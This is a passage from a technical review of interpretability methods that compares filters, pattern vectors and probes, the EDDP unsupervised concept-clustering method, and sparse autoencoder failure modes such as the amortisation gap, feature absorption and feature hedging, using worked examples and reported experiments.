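The pattern gave the best result in five of the six cases, most clearly for the timestamp in VGG-16. It also lowered accuracy in some networks, for example from 0.84 to 0.76 on clean images in ResNet18. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the one exception may be due to other useful signals that correlate with the artefact's direction. For a real artefact, sticking plasters in the skin photographs, the choice of vector made little difference to accuracy, partly because two of the networks had hardly relied on the plasters. The researchers still recommend filters for tasks that only require detecting a concept.

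### Probes and mean differences in language models

Given texts with and without some property, researchers who study language models can train a logistic-regression probe on the activations or subtract one group's mean activation, m₀, from the other's, m₁. If both groups have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix C, the ideal probe's weight vector is proportional to C⁻¹(m₁ − m₀). The two vectors then point the same way only if multiplying by C leaves the direction of m₁ − m₀ unchanged, as it does when the activations vary equally in all directions.

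The algebra doesn't depend on the type of network, so a probe is a poor choice for steering a language model whenever the two vectors are far apart. Park and colleagues' steering experiment with Gemma-3-4B is consistent with this. Pahde and colleagues measured the gap in image classifiers, so their results are not direct evidence of how large it usually is in language models.

### When concepts occur together

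All of this rests on the assumption that everything else in the activation is uncorrelated with the concept. Haufe and colleagues' simulation satisfied it by design, but real data often don't. In the model with many concepts that Doumanoglou and colleagues use, x = S a + D b + c, the covariance formula for concept i gives

cov[x, aᵢ] / var[aᵢ] = sᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ sⱼ cov(aⱼ, aᵢ) / var(aᵢ),

provided that the distractors in D are independent of the concept. Every other concept that varies together with concept i adds some of its own direction to the estimate.

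Suppose that "boat" and "water" have orthogonal encoding directions s₁ and s₂ of length 1, and that their signal values have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. The estimate for "boat" is then s₁ + 0.5 s₂. Its cosine similarity to s₁ is 0.89, an error of 27 degrees, and collecting more photographs of the same kind won't reduce it. If the signal value of "water" has twice the standard deviation of that of "boat", the cosine similarity falls to 0.71. Many weak correlations can also produce a large error. If "water" is replaced by ten such concepts, each with the same variance as "boat" and a correlation of 0.3 with it, the cosine similarity is 0.73.

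In this example, the filter is the better estimate. Without noise, the least-squares filter for "boat" is exactly s₁, because the two encoding directions are orthogonal. So patterns don't always align better with s than filters do. The filter deviates from s when directions in the network overlap, and the pattern deviates from s when concepts are correlated in the data.

Haufe and colleagues are less concerned about correlated brain processes. They argue that a pattern which also highlights a correlated process remains interpretable, because the two processes are statistically related. That is reasonable for a neuroscientist who wants to know where task-related activity shows up, but it doesn't help someone who wants to add "boat" to an activation without adding "water". Haufe and colleagues also point out that researchers cannot tell from data analysis alone whether two processes are naturally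 linked or whether the experiment happened to trigger them together. Researchers who study artificial networks have an advantage because they can edit a single concept in the input, as in the paired images.

### Separating correlated concepts

When labels exist for all the concepts involved, the general form of Haufe and colleagues' formula already offers a remedy. For several signals at once, the patterns are

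S = Cov(x, a) Cov(a)⁻¹,

where a is now the vector of all the signal values. This is a multiple regression of the activations on the concepts. In the example with boats and water, Cov(x, a) equals S Cov(a), so the formula returns both encoding directions exactly. Its weakness is that any correlated concept without a label still leaks into the estimates. Strong correlations also make the result imprecise. The variance of the estimates grows in proportion to 1/(1 − r²), which is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5 but about 10 for a correlation of 0.95.

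Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, took a different approach. They fit the pattern vectors of all the concepts together and add a penalty,

α ‖C Cᵀ − I‖²,

where the rows of C are the concept vectors. The penalty is zero when the vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and α sets its strength. With a very large α, the vectors become orthogonal but lose their connection to the concepts. An optional weight lets the user penalise chosen pairs more heavily.

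They tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes. The ordinary pattern vectors for attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "moustache", had similar directions. The penalty made the vectors almost perfectly orthogonal and only slightly reduced how well they separated portraits with an attribute from portraits without it. Separation improved for some attributes, such as "pale skin", and got worse for others, such as "young".

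Erogullari and colleagues treat separation as a proxy for a correct direction. This proxy is weak because the filters in Pahde and colleagues' experiments separated the classes better but aligned worse. Erogullari and colleagues' steering tests are more convincing. When they added the ordinary "necktie" vector inside an image generator, the portraits also gained moustaches and glasses, which the orthogonal vector largely avoided. In another test, they stamped a time mostly on portraits of blond people and often added a white box to the stamped images. Suppressing the timestamp with the ordinary vector greatly reduced accuracy on clean images, whereas with the orthogonal vector the network did well on both clean and stamped images.

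Whether the penalty brings the vectors closer to the truth depends on whether the network's own directions are orthogonal. The ordinary estimates in the example, s₁ + 0.5 s₂ and s₂ + 0.5 s₁, have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and turning both by the same amount until they are at right angles recovers s₁ and s₂ exactly. But if the network's directions for two concepts are 60 degrees apart and the concepts vary independently in the data, the ordinary estimates are already correct, and the same procedure turns each of them 15 degrees away from the truth. Kim and colleagues regard some overlap as natural for related concepts such as brown and black hair. Erogullari and colleagues argue that a layer with far more dimensions than labelled concepts has enough room for orthogonal vectors. There is enough room for the 40 labelled attributes, but the network has to store all its other features in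 the same space.

### Errors that pass from the filter to the pattern

An estimate computed from a learned filter can also be wrong because the filter is wrong. In the earlier example, the encoding direction is (1, 0) and the distractor lies at 45 degrees to it. Suppose the filter is also (1, 0), which lets part of the distractor through. If the concept and the distractor are independent and have equal variance, converting this filter gives the pattern (1, 0.33), which is 18 degrees from the encoding direction. The filter w and the pattern s satisfy w · s = 1 and form a matched pair, but the filter's reading of the concept and the estimated encoding direction are both wrong.

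For this reason, Haufe and colleagues advise judging a pattern together with the accuracy of the filter it was computed from. Researchers who have labels can avoid the problem by computing the covariance with the labels instead of with the filter's output. Without labels, only that output is available, so Doumanoglou and colleagues try to limit the resulting bias by estimating each encoding direction only from samples that contain the concept.

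## Learning pairs without labels by clustering activations

Without labels, a method has to work out which samples share a concept as well as its encoding and decoding directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues developed Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs (EDDP) to do this. Given a trained image classifier and unlabelled images, EDDP clusters the activations of image patches and learns a filter and an encoding direction for each cluster. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it doesn't reconstruct the activations. Researchers name the clusters afterwards by checking which labelled concept each filter detects best.

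### Two earlier methods that learned only filters

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, observed that only a few of the concepts a network may represent apply to any one image patch. For example, a patch that shows part of a red car doesn't show a plane or the sky, and it isn't white. Only a few of the correct filters should therefore respond to each patch, and their method searches for a set of filters with this property.

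It also requires the filters to be orthogonal. If the filters for "car" and "red" formed an acute angle, cars would tend to register as red. Filters for mutually exclusive concepts could be more than 90 degrees apart, but a large number of filters can't all be much more than 90 degrees from one another. With 512 vectors, the smallest angle between any two is at most 90.1 degrees.

The restriction is strong because, when there are as many orthogonal unit filters as dimensions, the only encoding directions they can read exactly are the filters themselves. The 2023 method therefore does not allow s and w to differ, at least in the standardised coordinates it uses.

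*Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) added information from the rest of the network. If a classifier recognises a park by its trees, benches and people, removing those concepts from the activations should leave its output with high entropy, meaning that the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. The method moves each activation backwards along the filters of the concepts it contains and favours filters for which the resulting output has high entropy.

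To measure the variety of concepts found, the researchers took the best detector for each labelled concept and added up these detectors' intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area shared by a detector's map and the labelled region, divided by the total area they cover. The score rose by 45%, from 18.5 to 26.9, for a ResNet50 trained to recognise actions, but by only 3% for VGG16.

EDDP addresses three limitations of these two methods. Both learn only filters. The 2024 method also uses its filters to write, which changes distractors along with the concept, and it ignores the absence of a concept as possible evidence for a class.

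### Sorting patches into clusters

EDDP gives each concept a detector,

yᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x − bᵢ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The output lies between 0 and 1 and exceeds 0.5 when the reading wᵢ · x is above the threshold bᵢ. The patches whose output exceeds 0.5 form cluster i. A patch can belong to several clusters or to none.

The sparsity loss is the entropy −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, where qᵢ is yᵢ divided by the sum of all the detectors' outputs. It is 0 if a single detector responds to the patch and log₂ k if k detectors respond equally. Because of the division, a patch whose only response is a feeble 0.01 also gets a perfect score. EDDP therefore needs several other losses:

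- The maximum activation loss, −Σ qᵢ log₂ yᵢ, is 6.6 for that patch and reaches 0 only when the responding detectors are fully confident.
- The focal sparsity loss replaces the plain average of the sparsity loss over patches with one that gives more weight to patches in many clusters.
- The inactive classifier loss penalises clusters below a minimum size, which was 400 patches for ResNet18.
- The excessively active classifier loss penalises clusters above a maximum size, which was 50,000 patches for ResNet18.
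- The maximum margin loss is the average length of the filters, since a shorter filter leaves a wider margin between a cluster and the remaining patches.

EDDP no longer requires orthogonal filters. When Doumanoglou and colleagues dropped this requirement for ResNet18, the average number of detectors responding to a patch fell from 2.25 to 1.09, and the detectors' precision rose from 0.71 to 0.88. The variety score fell from 26.4 to 19.1, but adding the focal sparsity loss and the maximum cluster size raised it to 29.0.

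### Signal vectors

The covariance formula can turn a filter's reading zᵢ = wᵢ · x into an encoding direction. But if concepts are correlated, applying the formula to all patches gives the biased estimates described in the previous section. This often happens with mutually exclusive concepts. For example, a patch filled by a car contains no tree, so the signal values of "car" and "tree" are negatively correlated over the whole dataset, and the estimate for "car" has some of the "tree" direction subtracted from it.

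EDDP avoids this by applying the formula only to patches that contain the concept, according to its own detector:

ŝᵢ = cov[x, zᵢ | yᵢ > 0.5] / var[zᵢ | yᵢ > 0.5]

The result is the signal vector. All the patches in the "car" cluster lack trees, so the contrast between car patches and tree patches no longer affects the estimate. The signal value of "tree" may still vary slightly among these patches, but Doumanoglou and colleagues assume this variation is independent of how strongly "car" is present. They expect concepts from different groups, such as objects and colours, to be independent even without sub-sampling.

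The correction needs graded readings, so it can't be applied to the difference of means, which uses yes-or-no labels. Such a label is the same for every patch in the cluster, so it has no variance there and the formula doesn't work.

Sub-sampling also removes only one kind of dependence. It helps when concepts affect each other's presence, but not when their strengths are related among the patches that contain the concept. Suppose that the average signal value of "water" varies linearly with that of "boat", with slope r. Then cov[a₂, a₁]/var[a₁] equals r both in the whole dataset and in any subset chosen by the value of a₁, so the estimate for "boat" contains r times the "water" direction either way. Photographs could plausibly contain such relations, because a patch has a fixed area, and the more of it a boat fills, the less room there is for water.

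### The filter-signal orthogonality loss

Errors in a filter's readings carry over to the signal vector. To keep other concepts out of the readings, EDDP penalises the cosine similarity between each filter and the signal vectors of all other concepts:

L = √( mean over i, j of cᵢⱼ² ), where cᵢⱼ = cos(wᵢ, ŝⱼ) for i ≠ j, and cᵢᵢ = 0.

Since ŝⱼ comes from the readings in cluster j, the inner product in this loss has a second meaning:

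wᵢ · ŝⱼ = cov[zᵢ, zⱼ | yⱼ > 0.5] / var[zⱼ | yⱼ > 0.5]

The loss is zero exactly when the readings of different concepts are uncorrelated within each cluster, so it imposes the independence assumption on the readings and cannot test it. If the true strengths of "boat" and "water" are correlated among boat patches, the loss penalizes the correct filters, and training will favour incorrect filters whose readings are uncorrelated.

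Distractors are a separate problem, because EDDP never estimates them. Even if a filter is orthogonal to all other concepts, its reading relative to the average is

aᵢ − mean(aᵢ) + Σ_f [(wᵢ · d_f)/(wᵢ · sᵢ)] (b_f − mean(b_f)),

where the sum runs over the distractors. Doumanoglou and colleagues expect this error to be small, because distractors carry no information about the concept and training may turn the filters away from them.

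In real image classifiers, the loss settled near 0.02 when they used it in training and was often near 0.1 when they didn't. They regard 0.1 as fairly close to orthogonal, but in ResNet18's last convolutional layer it would mean more overlap than expected by chance. That layer has 512 dimensions, so unrelated directions in it have a typical cosine of 1/√512, or about 0.04.

### Uncertainty Region Alignment

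The losses so far depend only on the activations, so they can't show whether later layers use a concept. Uncertainty Region Alignment also depends on the rest of the network. It is based on the hypothesis that the network's class prediction should be uncertain when the activations are ambiguous about every concept. This method doesn't require knowing in advance which concepts count for or against which class.

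An activation is ambiguous about every concept if each reading equals its threshold, wᵢ · x = bᵢ. EDDP moves the activation x of each patch to a point x′ = x − dx that satisfies all these equations. It then applies the layer's activation function, passes the result through the remaining layers and calculates the loss

L = −H(f(X′)),

where X′ stands for the altered activations of the whole image, f for the later layers and H for the entropy of the class probabilities.

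There are two ways to choose dx. Let W be the matrix with the filters as columns, Ŝ the matrix with the signal vectors as columns, and b the list of thresholds, and let ⁺ denote the pseudo-inverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that don't have one. The unconstrained form takes the shortest route:

dx = (Wᵀ)⁺ (Wᵀx − b)

The constrained form moves only along the signal vectors:

dx = Ŝ (WᵀŜ)⁺ (Wᵀx − b)

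The two-dimensional example from the first section shows the difference. With the distractor at 45 degrees, the filter was (1, −1), and the activation at (4.41, 1.41) contained 3 units of the feature and 2 of the distractor. If the threshold is 1, both forms have to lower the filter's reading from 3 to 1. The unconstrained form moves along the filter to (3.41, 2.41), where the feature is 1 but the distractor has risen to 3.41. The constrained form moves to (2.41, 1.41), where the feature is 1 and the distractor is still 2. The constrained form leaves the distractor unchanged as long as the signal vector is correct.

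Neither form can identify individual concepts. If the filters are linearly independent, mixing them and their thresholds with an invertible matrix Q, so that Wᵀ becomes QWᵀ and b becomes Qb, gives equations with the same solutions, and dx doesn't change. Mixing the signal vectors among themselves doesn't change dx either. If "boat" and "sky" had orthogonal directions and EDDP had learned both pairs turned by 45 degrees, the alignment loss would be the same as for the correct pairs. The loss can move the whole set of directions towards the part of activation space that the network uses, but the clustering losses have to separate the concepts within it.

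The constrained form also loses its advantage when there are as many concepts as dimensions. If W and Ŝ are invertible, the equations Wᵀx′ = b have a single solution, so both forms move every patch to the same point, whatever the signal vectors are. The alignment loss then does not directly constrain the encoding directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested numbers of concepts equal to three quarters, seven eighths and all of the number of dimensions, and this problem applies to the last.

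Moving activations only a random 10 to 50% of the way gave better results in the real networks. The network was therefore supposed to be unsure about activations that were still some distance from full ambiguity, which the original hypothesis doesn't imply.

To see whether the learned directions matter to the network, the researchers added each signal vector to the activations and counted how many had a statistically significant effect on at least one class:

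| Alignment loss | Orthogonality loss | ResNet18 (of 448) | EfficientNet (of 1,120) | ResNet50 (of 1,792) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 291 | 93 | 370 |
| Unconstrained | No | 264 | 107 | 393 |
| Constrained | No | 322 | 426 | 1,154 |
| Unconstrained | Yes | 296 | 668 | 1,676 |
| Constrained | Yes | 296 | 673 | 1,353 |

The unconstrained form made little difference by itself, but the constrained form greatly increased the number of influential directions in two of the three networks. The orthogonality loss increased it at least as much in the same two networks, even though it doesn't use the later layers, so alignment with the network's predictions can't explain all of the gain in influence.

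### Constrained optimisation and the four training stages

Several of the losses conflict. Confident detectors need long filters, for example, while a wide margin needs short ones. Adding up all the losses would require a carefully chosen weight for each. EDDP instead minimises only the focal sparsity and alignment losses and sets upper limits for the others. For ResNet18, the problem was to minimise

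2.6 × focal sparsity + 0.25 × alignment

subject to a maximum activation loss of at most 0.8, a margin loss of at most 5, an orthogonality loss of at most 0.01, and no penalty for cluster size. The researchers solve this with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds penalties for exceeding the limits and adjusts them during training. The limits are targets more than guarantees, since the orthogonality loss settled at about twice its limit.

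Training has four stages:

1. Learn orthogonal filters and their thresholds with the 2024 method, using the unconstrained alignment loss in place of the older loss based on the network's predictions.
2. Drop the orthogonality and standardisation requirements, add the focal sparsity loss and the maximum cluster size, and continue training.
3. Calculate initial signal vectors from the filters' readings.
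4. Train the filters, thresholds and signal vectors together, with the constrained alignment loss and the orthogonality loss.

In its last stage, the full method, EDDP-C, computes the signal vectors from the current filters and running estimates of the covariance, so the two directions of a pair change together. A simpler variant, EDDP-U, keeps the unconstrained alignment loss, omits the orthogonality loss, and computes the signal vectors after the filters have been trained.

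EDDP trains without labels, but labels influenced its settings. The weights 2.6 and 0.25 match the best values for ResNet18 from the 2024 paper, where Doumanoglou and colleagues compared settings using labelled images. Someone who applies EDDP to medical scans, for example, may have no labelled data to check whether these values still work.

### The synthetic experiment

To compare learned directions with true ones, Doumanoglou and colleagues built a small dataset from the signal-distractor model. Activations have 8 dimensions and contain 3 concepts and 2 distractors, whose directions are random unit vectors with pairwise cosine similarities from 0.21 to 0.45. Each of the 3,000 artificial images has two patches with exactly one concept each, and the pair of concepts determines the image's class. Signal values are uniformly distributed between 2.75 and 5 for the present concept and between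 0 and 2.25 for the two absent ones. Distractor values are uniform between 0 and 5, and every activation has a constant offset of 10 in each dimension. A classifier that averages the two patches and applies one linear layer reached 96% accuracy.

The distributions show how much sub-sampling should matter. Each concept is present in a third of the patches, and its average signal value is 3.875 when present and 1.125 when absent, a difference of 2.75. Over the whole dataset, the variance of a signal value is

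2.25²/12 + (1/3)(2/3)(2.75²) = 0.42 + 1.68 = 2.10.

Two concepts never occur in the same patch, so the covariance of their signal values is

−(1/3)²(2.75²) = −0.84.

Dividing this by the variance gives −0.40. Without sub-sampling, the estimate of the first encoding direction is therefore about s₁ − 0.4 s₂ − 0.4 s₃. The cosine similarities between the true directions are 0.33 for s₁ and s₂, 0.42 for s₁ and s₃, and 0.21 for s₂ and s₃. The estimate has an inner product of 0.70 with s₁ and a length of 0.89, so its cosine similarity to s₁ is 0.79, an error of 38 degrees. For the other two concepts, the cosine similarity is 0.78. More data wouldn't reduce these errors. Perfect labels wouldn't either, because the difference of means computed from them is proportional to s₁ − 0.5 s₂ − 0.5 s₃, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.68 to s₁.

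Within the patches that contain the first concept, all the signal values are independent, and the formula returns s₁ apart from sampling error. The experimental results were consistent with this: given the true signal values, signal vectors aligned perfectly with the encoding directions, while the same formula without sub-sampling was less reliable.

Sub-sampling makes the estimate noisier because it uses 2,000 patches instead of 6,000 and reduces the standard deviation of the signal value from 1.45 to 0.65. As a result, chance correlations with a distractor typically add 0.05 times the distractor's direction to the estimate, compared with 0.013 times without sub-sampling. The added noise is small here, but it could be large for a concept that appears in only a few hundred patches.

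In the main test, EDDP learned everything without the true signal values. Each detector found one concept with an IoU of 1.0 and never responded to the other two. The typical error of the readings was 0.06, or 4% of the signal values' standard deviation, and the signal vectors again aligned perfectly with the true encoding directions. Without the orthogonality loss, the error was 0.31, or 21% of the standard deviation, although the detectors were still perfect.

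A perfect detector can have an inaccurate filter because there is a gap between the two ranges of signal values. For example, a filter could output a₁ + 0.09 b, where b is the amount of a distractor. Its lowest output with the concept is 2.75, and its highest without it is 2.25 + 0.45 = 2.70, so a threshold between them still separates all the patches. But within the cluster, the variance of the distractor is 4.9 times that of the signal value, so the signal vector becomes proportional to s₁ + 0.44 d. With the first distractor in the dataset, the cosine similarity between the signal vector and s₁ is 0.94, an error of 20 degrees.

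The orthogonality loss doesn't prevent this error. If only one filter responds to the distractor, its readings remain uncorrelated with those of the other filters, so the loss stays at zero. The filters learned in the experiment were still orthogonal to both distractors. The confidence and margin losses may be responsible, since the faulty filter in the example shrinks the gap between the two groups of readings from 0.5 to 0.05. In a real network, the groups probably overlap, so these losses may do less to prevent the error.

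Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that several older methods could not solve this problem even in theory. Principal component analysis finds only orthogonal directions, non-negative matrix factorisation finds only directions without negative entries, and k-means clustering finds the centres of groups. They don't discuss how a sparse autoencoder would perform on these data.

The data satisfy EDDP's assumptions by design, so the experiment shows that EDDP can recover true pairs when those assumptions hold. Each patch contains exactly one concept, signal values are independent within each cluster, and distractors are independent of the concepts. There are also only five directions in eight dimensions, so exact filters exist.

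### What changes in real networks

Doumanoglou and colleagues also applied EDDP to the last convolutional layer of five image classifiers, where they could check the pairs only indirectly, for example by generating images that raise a filter's reading. Some of their other measurements are relevant to the method's assumptions.

One assumption is that few concepts apply to each patch. In ResNet18, an average of 1.28 of EDDP's detectors responded to a patch, compared with 3.08 of a set of detectors trained with labels. The two sets had similar precision (0.81 and 0.84), but EDDP's recall was only 0.20, compared with 0.60. When the researchers combined all detectors with the same label, recall rose to 0.35 and precision fell to 0.73. Evidently, EDDP often divides a labelled concept among several pairs. Detection scores can't show whether this division is faithful. The network itself may distinguish,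 for example, several kinds of grass, in which case it is, or the sparsity loss may have split a single feature.

The orthogonality loss, which the synthetic experiment needed for accurate directions, usually made detectors match human labels less well in real networks. In ResNet50 with 2,048 clusters, adding it to EDDP-U lowered the sum of all the detectors' IoU scores from 209 to 121. The drop doesn't prove that the directions became less faithful, because a network's features need not match human labels. But a drop would also be expected if the strengths of real concepts are correlated within clusters and the loss pushes the filters away from the correct readings. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

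The most important difference may be that EDDP learned at most as many concepts as the layer has dimensions, whereas a network in superposition stores more features than that. Every feature EDDP doesn't learn becomes a distractor, so an exact filter may not exist. The researchers say nothing technical prevents EDDP from learning more concepts than dimensions. The formulas would still give an answer, but in general no activation would then be ambiguous about every concept at once, so minimizing the alignment loss would only give a compromise. The researchers leave such experiments to future work, along with tests on vision transformers and a comparison with sparse autoencoders, which usually have many more latents than the layer has dimensions.

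## Learning pairs by reconstruction: sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also learn direction pairs without labels, but by reconstructing activations. With more latents than the layer has dimensions, they could in principle give every feature in superposition its own pair.

### The equations

For an activation x, latent i has the value

zᵢ = σ(wᵢ · (x − b) + eᵢ),

where wᵢ is the latent's encoder vector, b is an offset shared by all latents, eᵢ is the latent's own bias, and σ is a function that turns small readings into zeros. The values of all the latents form the code. The autoencoder rebuilds the activation from the code as

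x̂ = Σ zᵢ ŝᵢ + b,

where ŝᵢ is the latent's decoder vector. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, write the training loss in a general form:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z) + α L_aux

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that aren't sparse. The third is optional and revives latents that have stopped activating.

This loss doesn't distinguish features from distractors. A distractor with a large variance adds as much to the error as a feature would, so some latents may end up describing noise. The loss also doesn't measure anything about the rest of the network. The learned pairs can be faithful only if the description of the activations that minimizes the loss is also the one the network uses.

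### Four ways to enforce sparsity

Researchers describe an autoencoder's sparsity by its L0, the average number of active latents per activation. Four methods of keeping it low are common:

- L1 penalty: σ is the rectifier (ReLU), and S(z) is the sum of the latents' values. The decoder vectors have a fixed length of 1, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the vectors.
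- TopK: σ keeps the k largest readings for each activation and sets the rest to zero. No penalty is necessary.
- BatchTopK: σ keeps the bk largest readings in a batch of b activations, so that k is only an average and complex inputs can use more latents.
- JumpReLU: σ leaves a reading unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. A penalty controls how many latents are active.

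The L1 penalty lowers the readings. Suppose one latent with the correct decoder vector reconstructs a feature of strength a, and let z be the latent's reading. The loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the reading is too low by λ/2. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, list TopK and JumpReLU among the remedies for this shrinkage.

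### Reading more features than there are dimensions

Let the columns of S be the encoding directions of m features in d dimensions, and let the columns of W be their filters. Reading every feature exactly with inner products requires WᵀS to be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But WᵀS has rank at most d, because the rank of a product can't exceed that of either factor, and W and S each have only d rows. So inner products can't read every feature exactly when there are more features than dimensions.

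A threshold can avoid this problem. For example, three features can have unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, with each vector used as its own filter. The cosine between any two is −0.5, so an activation that contains one unit of the first feature gives the readings 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU removes the negative values and returns the correct code (1, 0, 0). Positive interference needs a threshold above zero. In the pentagon from the first section, each filter picks up 31% of its neighbour's strength, and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.4 removes this when only one feature is present, at strength 1. The same threshold would also set a genuine feature of strength 0.3 to zero.

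The trick fails when several features are present at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example with the three vectors 120 degrees apart and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The readings after the ReLU are 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. But the autoencoder doesn't return 0.4, 0.2 and 0 either.

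### The amortisation gap

Every point in that plane has exactly one description with non-negative amounts of at most two of the three directions. A program that tried the combinations would find 0.4 and 0.2. Sparse coding, the older method, does a similar search by solving an optimisation problem for each activation. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one pass through its encoder. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

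O'Neill and colleagues prove that the gap can't be zero for an encoder made of one linear step and one simple nonlinearity, if there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. In the example with three vectors, the first latent must read 1 when the activation is s₁ and also when it is s₁ + s₂. Its filter w₁ must therefore satisfy w₁ · s₂ = 0 and, by the same argument, w₁ · s₃ = 0, so w₁ · (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) = 1. But s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is zero, so no such filter exists. In the general proof, the same reasoning shows that the matrix of readings would need a rank equal to the number of features, which the rank argument rules out.

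The theorem is about recovering every possible sparse code exactly. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with older results in which a one-step encoder recovers most codes approximately, given random data and a good starting point. How much accuracy the encoder loses in practice has to be measured. In synthetic tests with 16 features in 8 dimensions, the team trained encoders on the true codes and measured the correlation between true and predicted values. The correlation was about 0.1 higher for an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units than for the standard one. When the methods learned everything from the activations alone, sparse coding predicted the codes more than 10% better than the other methods.

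They also compared encoders on the language model GPT-2 Small. The encoder with a hidden layer had a slightly lower reconstruction error than the standard one (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active latents (31 against 36). Its latents were also easier to interpret. GPT-4o's descriptions of them predicted when they would activate with a median F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the standard autoencoder. But 22% of its latents never activated, twice as many as in the standard autoencoder. The researchers say the reason for the higher interpretability still needs investigation, and they didn't test TopK or JumpReLU.

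A stronger encoder also leaves no decoding direction whose faithfulness could be assessed. Each latent still has a decoder vector, and so an encoding direction, but its value no longer comes from an inner product with one vector. Some researchers have avoided such encoders out of a related concern that they might find features the network itself doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider avoiding them too restrictive, because activations themselves result from many rounds of computation. That explains how a complicated code could arise, but it doesn't show that the next layer, whose neurons also start with an inner product, can decode it.

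### Tied and untied weights

Some autoencoders use the same vector for reading and writing, which is called tying the weights. This halves the number of vectors to learn and simplifies the mathematics. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that tying does no harm in a model where the true directions are orthogonal and every latent matches a single feature. In that case the correct filter and the encoding direction coincide, as in the first section.

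The main argument for separate encoding and decoding vectors is that tying them causes an error when features overlap. In the first section's example with two directions at 45 degrees, a tied latent would have the value 4.41 instead of 3. A threshold doesn't help, because the interference is positive and the latent should be active.

A trained latent's two vectors may also differ for reasons other than overlap, because a filter that can turn away from a distractor can also turn away from part of its own feature. A low cosine between the vectors can therefore be a sign of either a good filter or a bad one.

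### Feature absorption

Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors for a parent feature and a child feature, where the child never occurs without the parent. "Starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are an example. Activations then contain p alone or p + c. A faithful autoencoder has one latent for each feature and needs both of them for p + c. The following two latents do the same work with one:

| Latent | Reads with | Writes | Value for p | Value for p + c |
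|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p − c | p | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | c | p + c | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. The first latent's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with the parent's direction, yet the latent does not activate when the child is present. The second latent has absorbed the parent's direction, so Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call the effect feature absorption. An L1 penalty also favours absorption, because with decoder vectors of length 1, the second latent's value for p + c is 1.41, while the faithful latents' values add up to 2.

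These latents also pass the check for matched pairs, because each encoder vector has an inner product of 1 with its own decoder vector and 0 with the other latent's, as the signal-distractor model requires. The encoder vectors are exact filters for a different pair of features, "parent without child" and "parent with child". The error is visible in the first latent's encoder vector, whose cosine with p is 0.71, and in the second latent's decoder vector, whose cosine with c is 0.71.

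Chanin, Wilken-Smith and their co-authors demonstrated the effect with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents learned all of them correctly. They then made a feature present in 5% of activations occur only together with one present in 25%. The autoencoder learned the absorbing solution for these two features and still learned the other two correctly. The absorbing solution reduces the average number of active latents for the pair only from 0.30 to 0.25, but the latent for the more common feature misses a fifth of that feature's occurrences.

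Every feature in this experiment had a strength of 1. If the strengths vary, the first latent measures the parent's strength minus the child's. If the parent has strength 3 and the child 2, the latent's activation is 1, so the parent is only partly absorbed. If the child is stronger than the parent, the first latent is inactive and the reconstruction contains too much of p. Training then favors complete absorption only if the gain in sparsity outweighs the added reconstruction error. Partial absorption occurs in practice. *SAEBench* (2025) extended the original measurement to cover it after manual inspection turned up cases that the older version missed.

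In language models, the researchers studied latents that respond to a word's first letter. One latent in an autoencoder for the small language model Gemma-2-2B detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this latent to zero reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. Once the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had this effect.

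Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more frequent in autoencoders with more latents or a lower L0. They think their count is an underestimate because it leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorbed direction.

Tying the weights would exclude the solution in the table, since each of its latents needs different encoding and decoding vectors, but it wouldn't exclude every mixture. Tied latents along p − c and p + c, scaled to length 1, reconstruct both kinds of activation exactly, with code values that add up to 1.41 in either case. The faithful latents' values add up to 1 + q on average, where q is the fraction of the parent's occurrences that include the child. An L1 penalty therefore favours the mixture once q exceeds 0.41.

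### Feature hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. An autoencoder with too few latents makes a different error, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. A latent that should represent one feature also includes part of a correlated feature, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a smaller error than reconstructing only one perfectly.

The simplest case is a single tied latent of length 1 and the same parent and child. Without biases, the reconstruction error is ‖x‖² − (l · x)², where l is the latent's vector, so training maximises the average of (l · x)². The best vector is proportional to p + r c, where r is the positive solution of

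q r² + (1 − q) r − q = 0.

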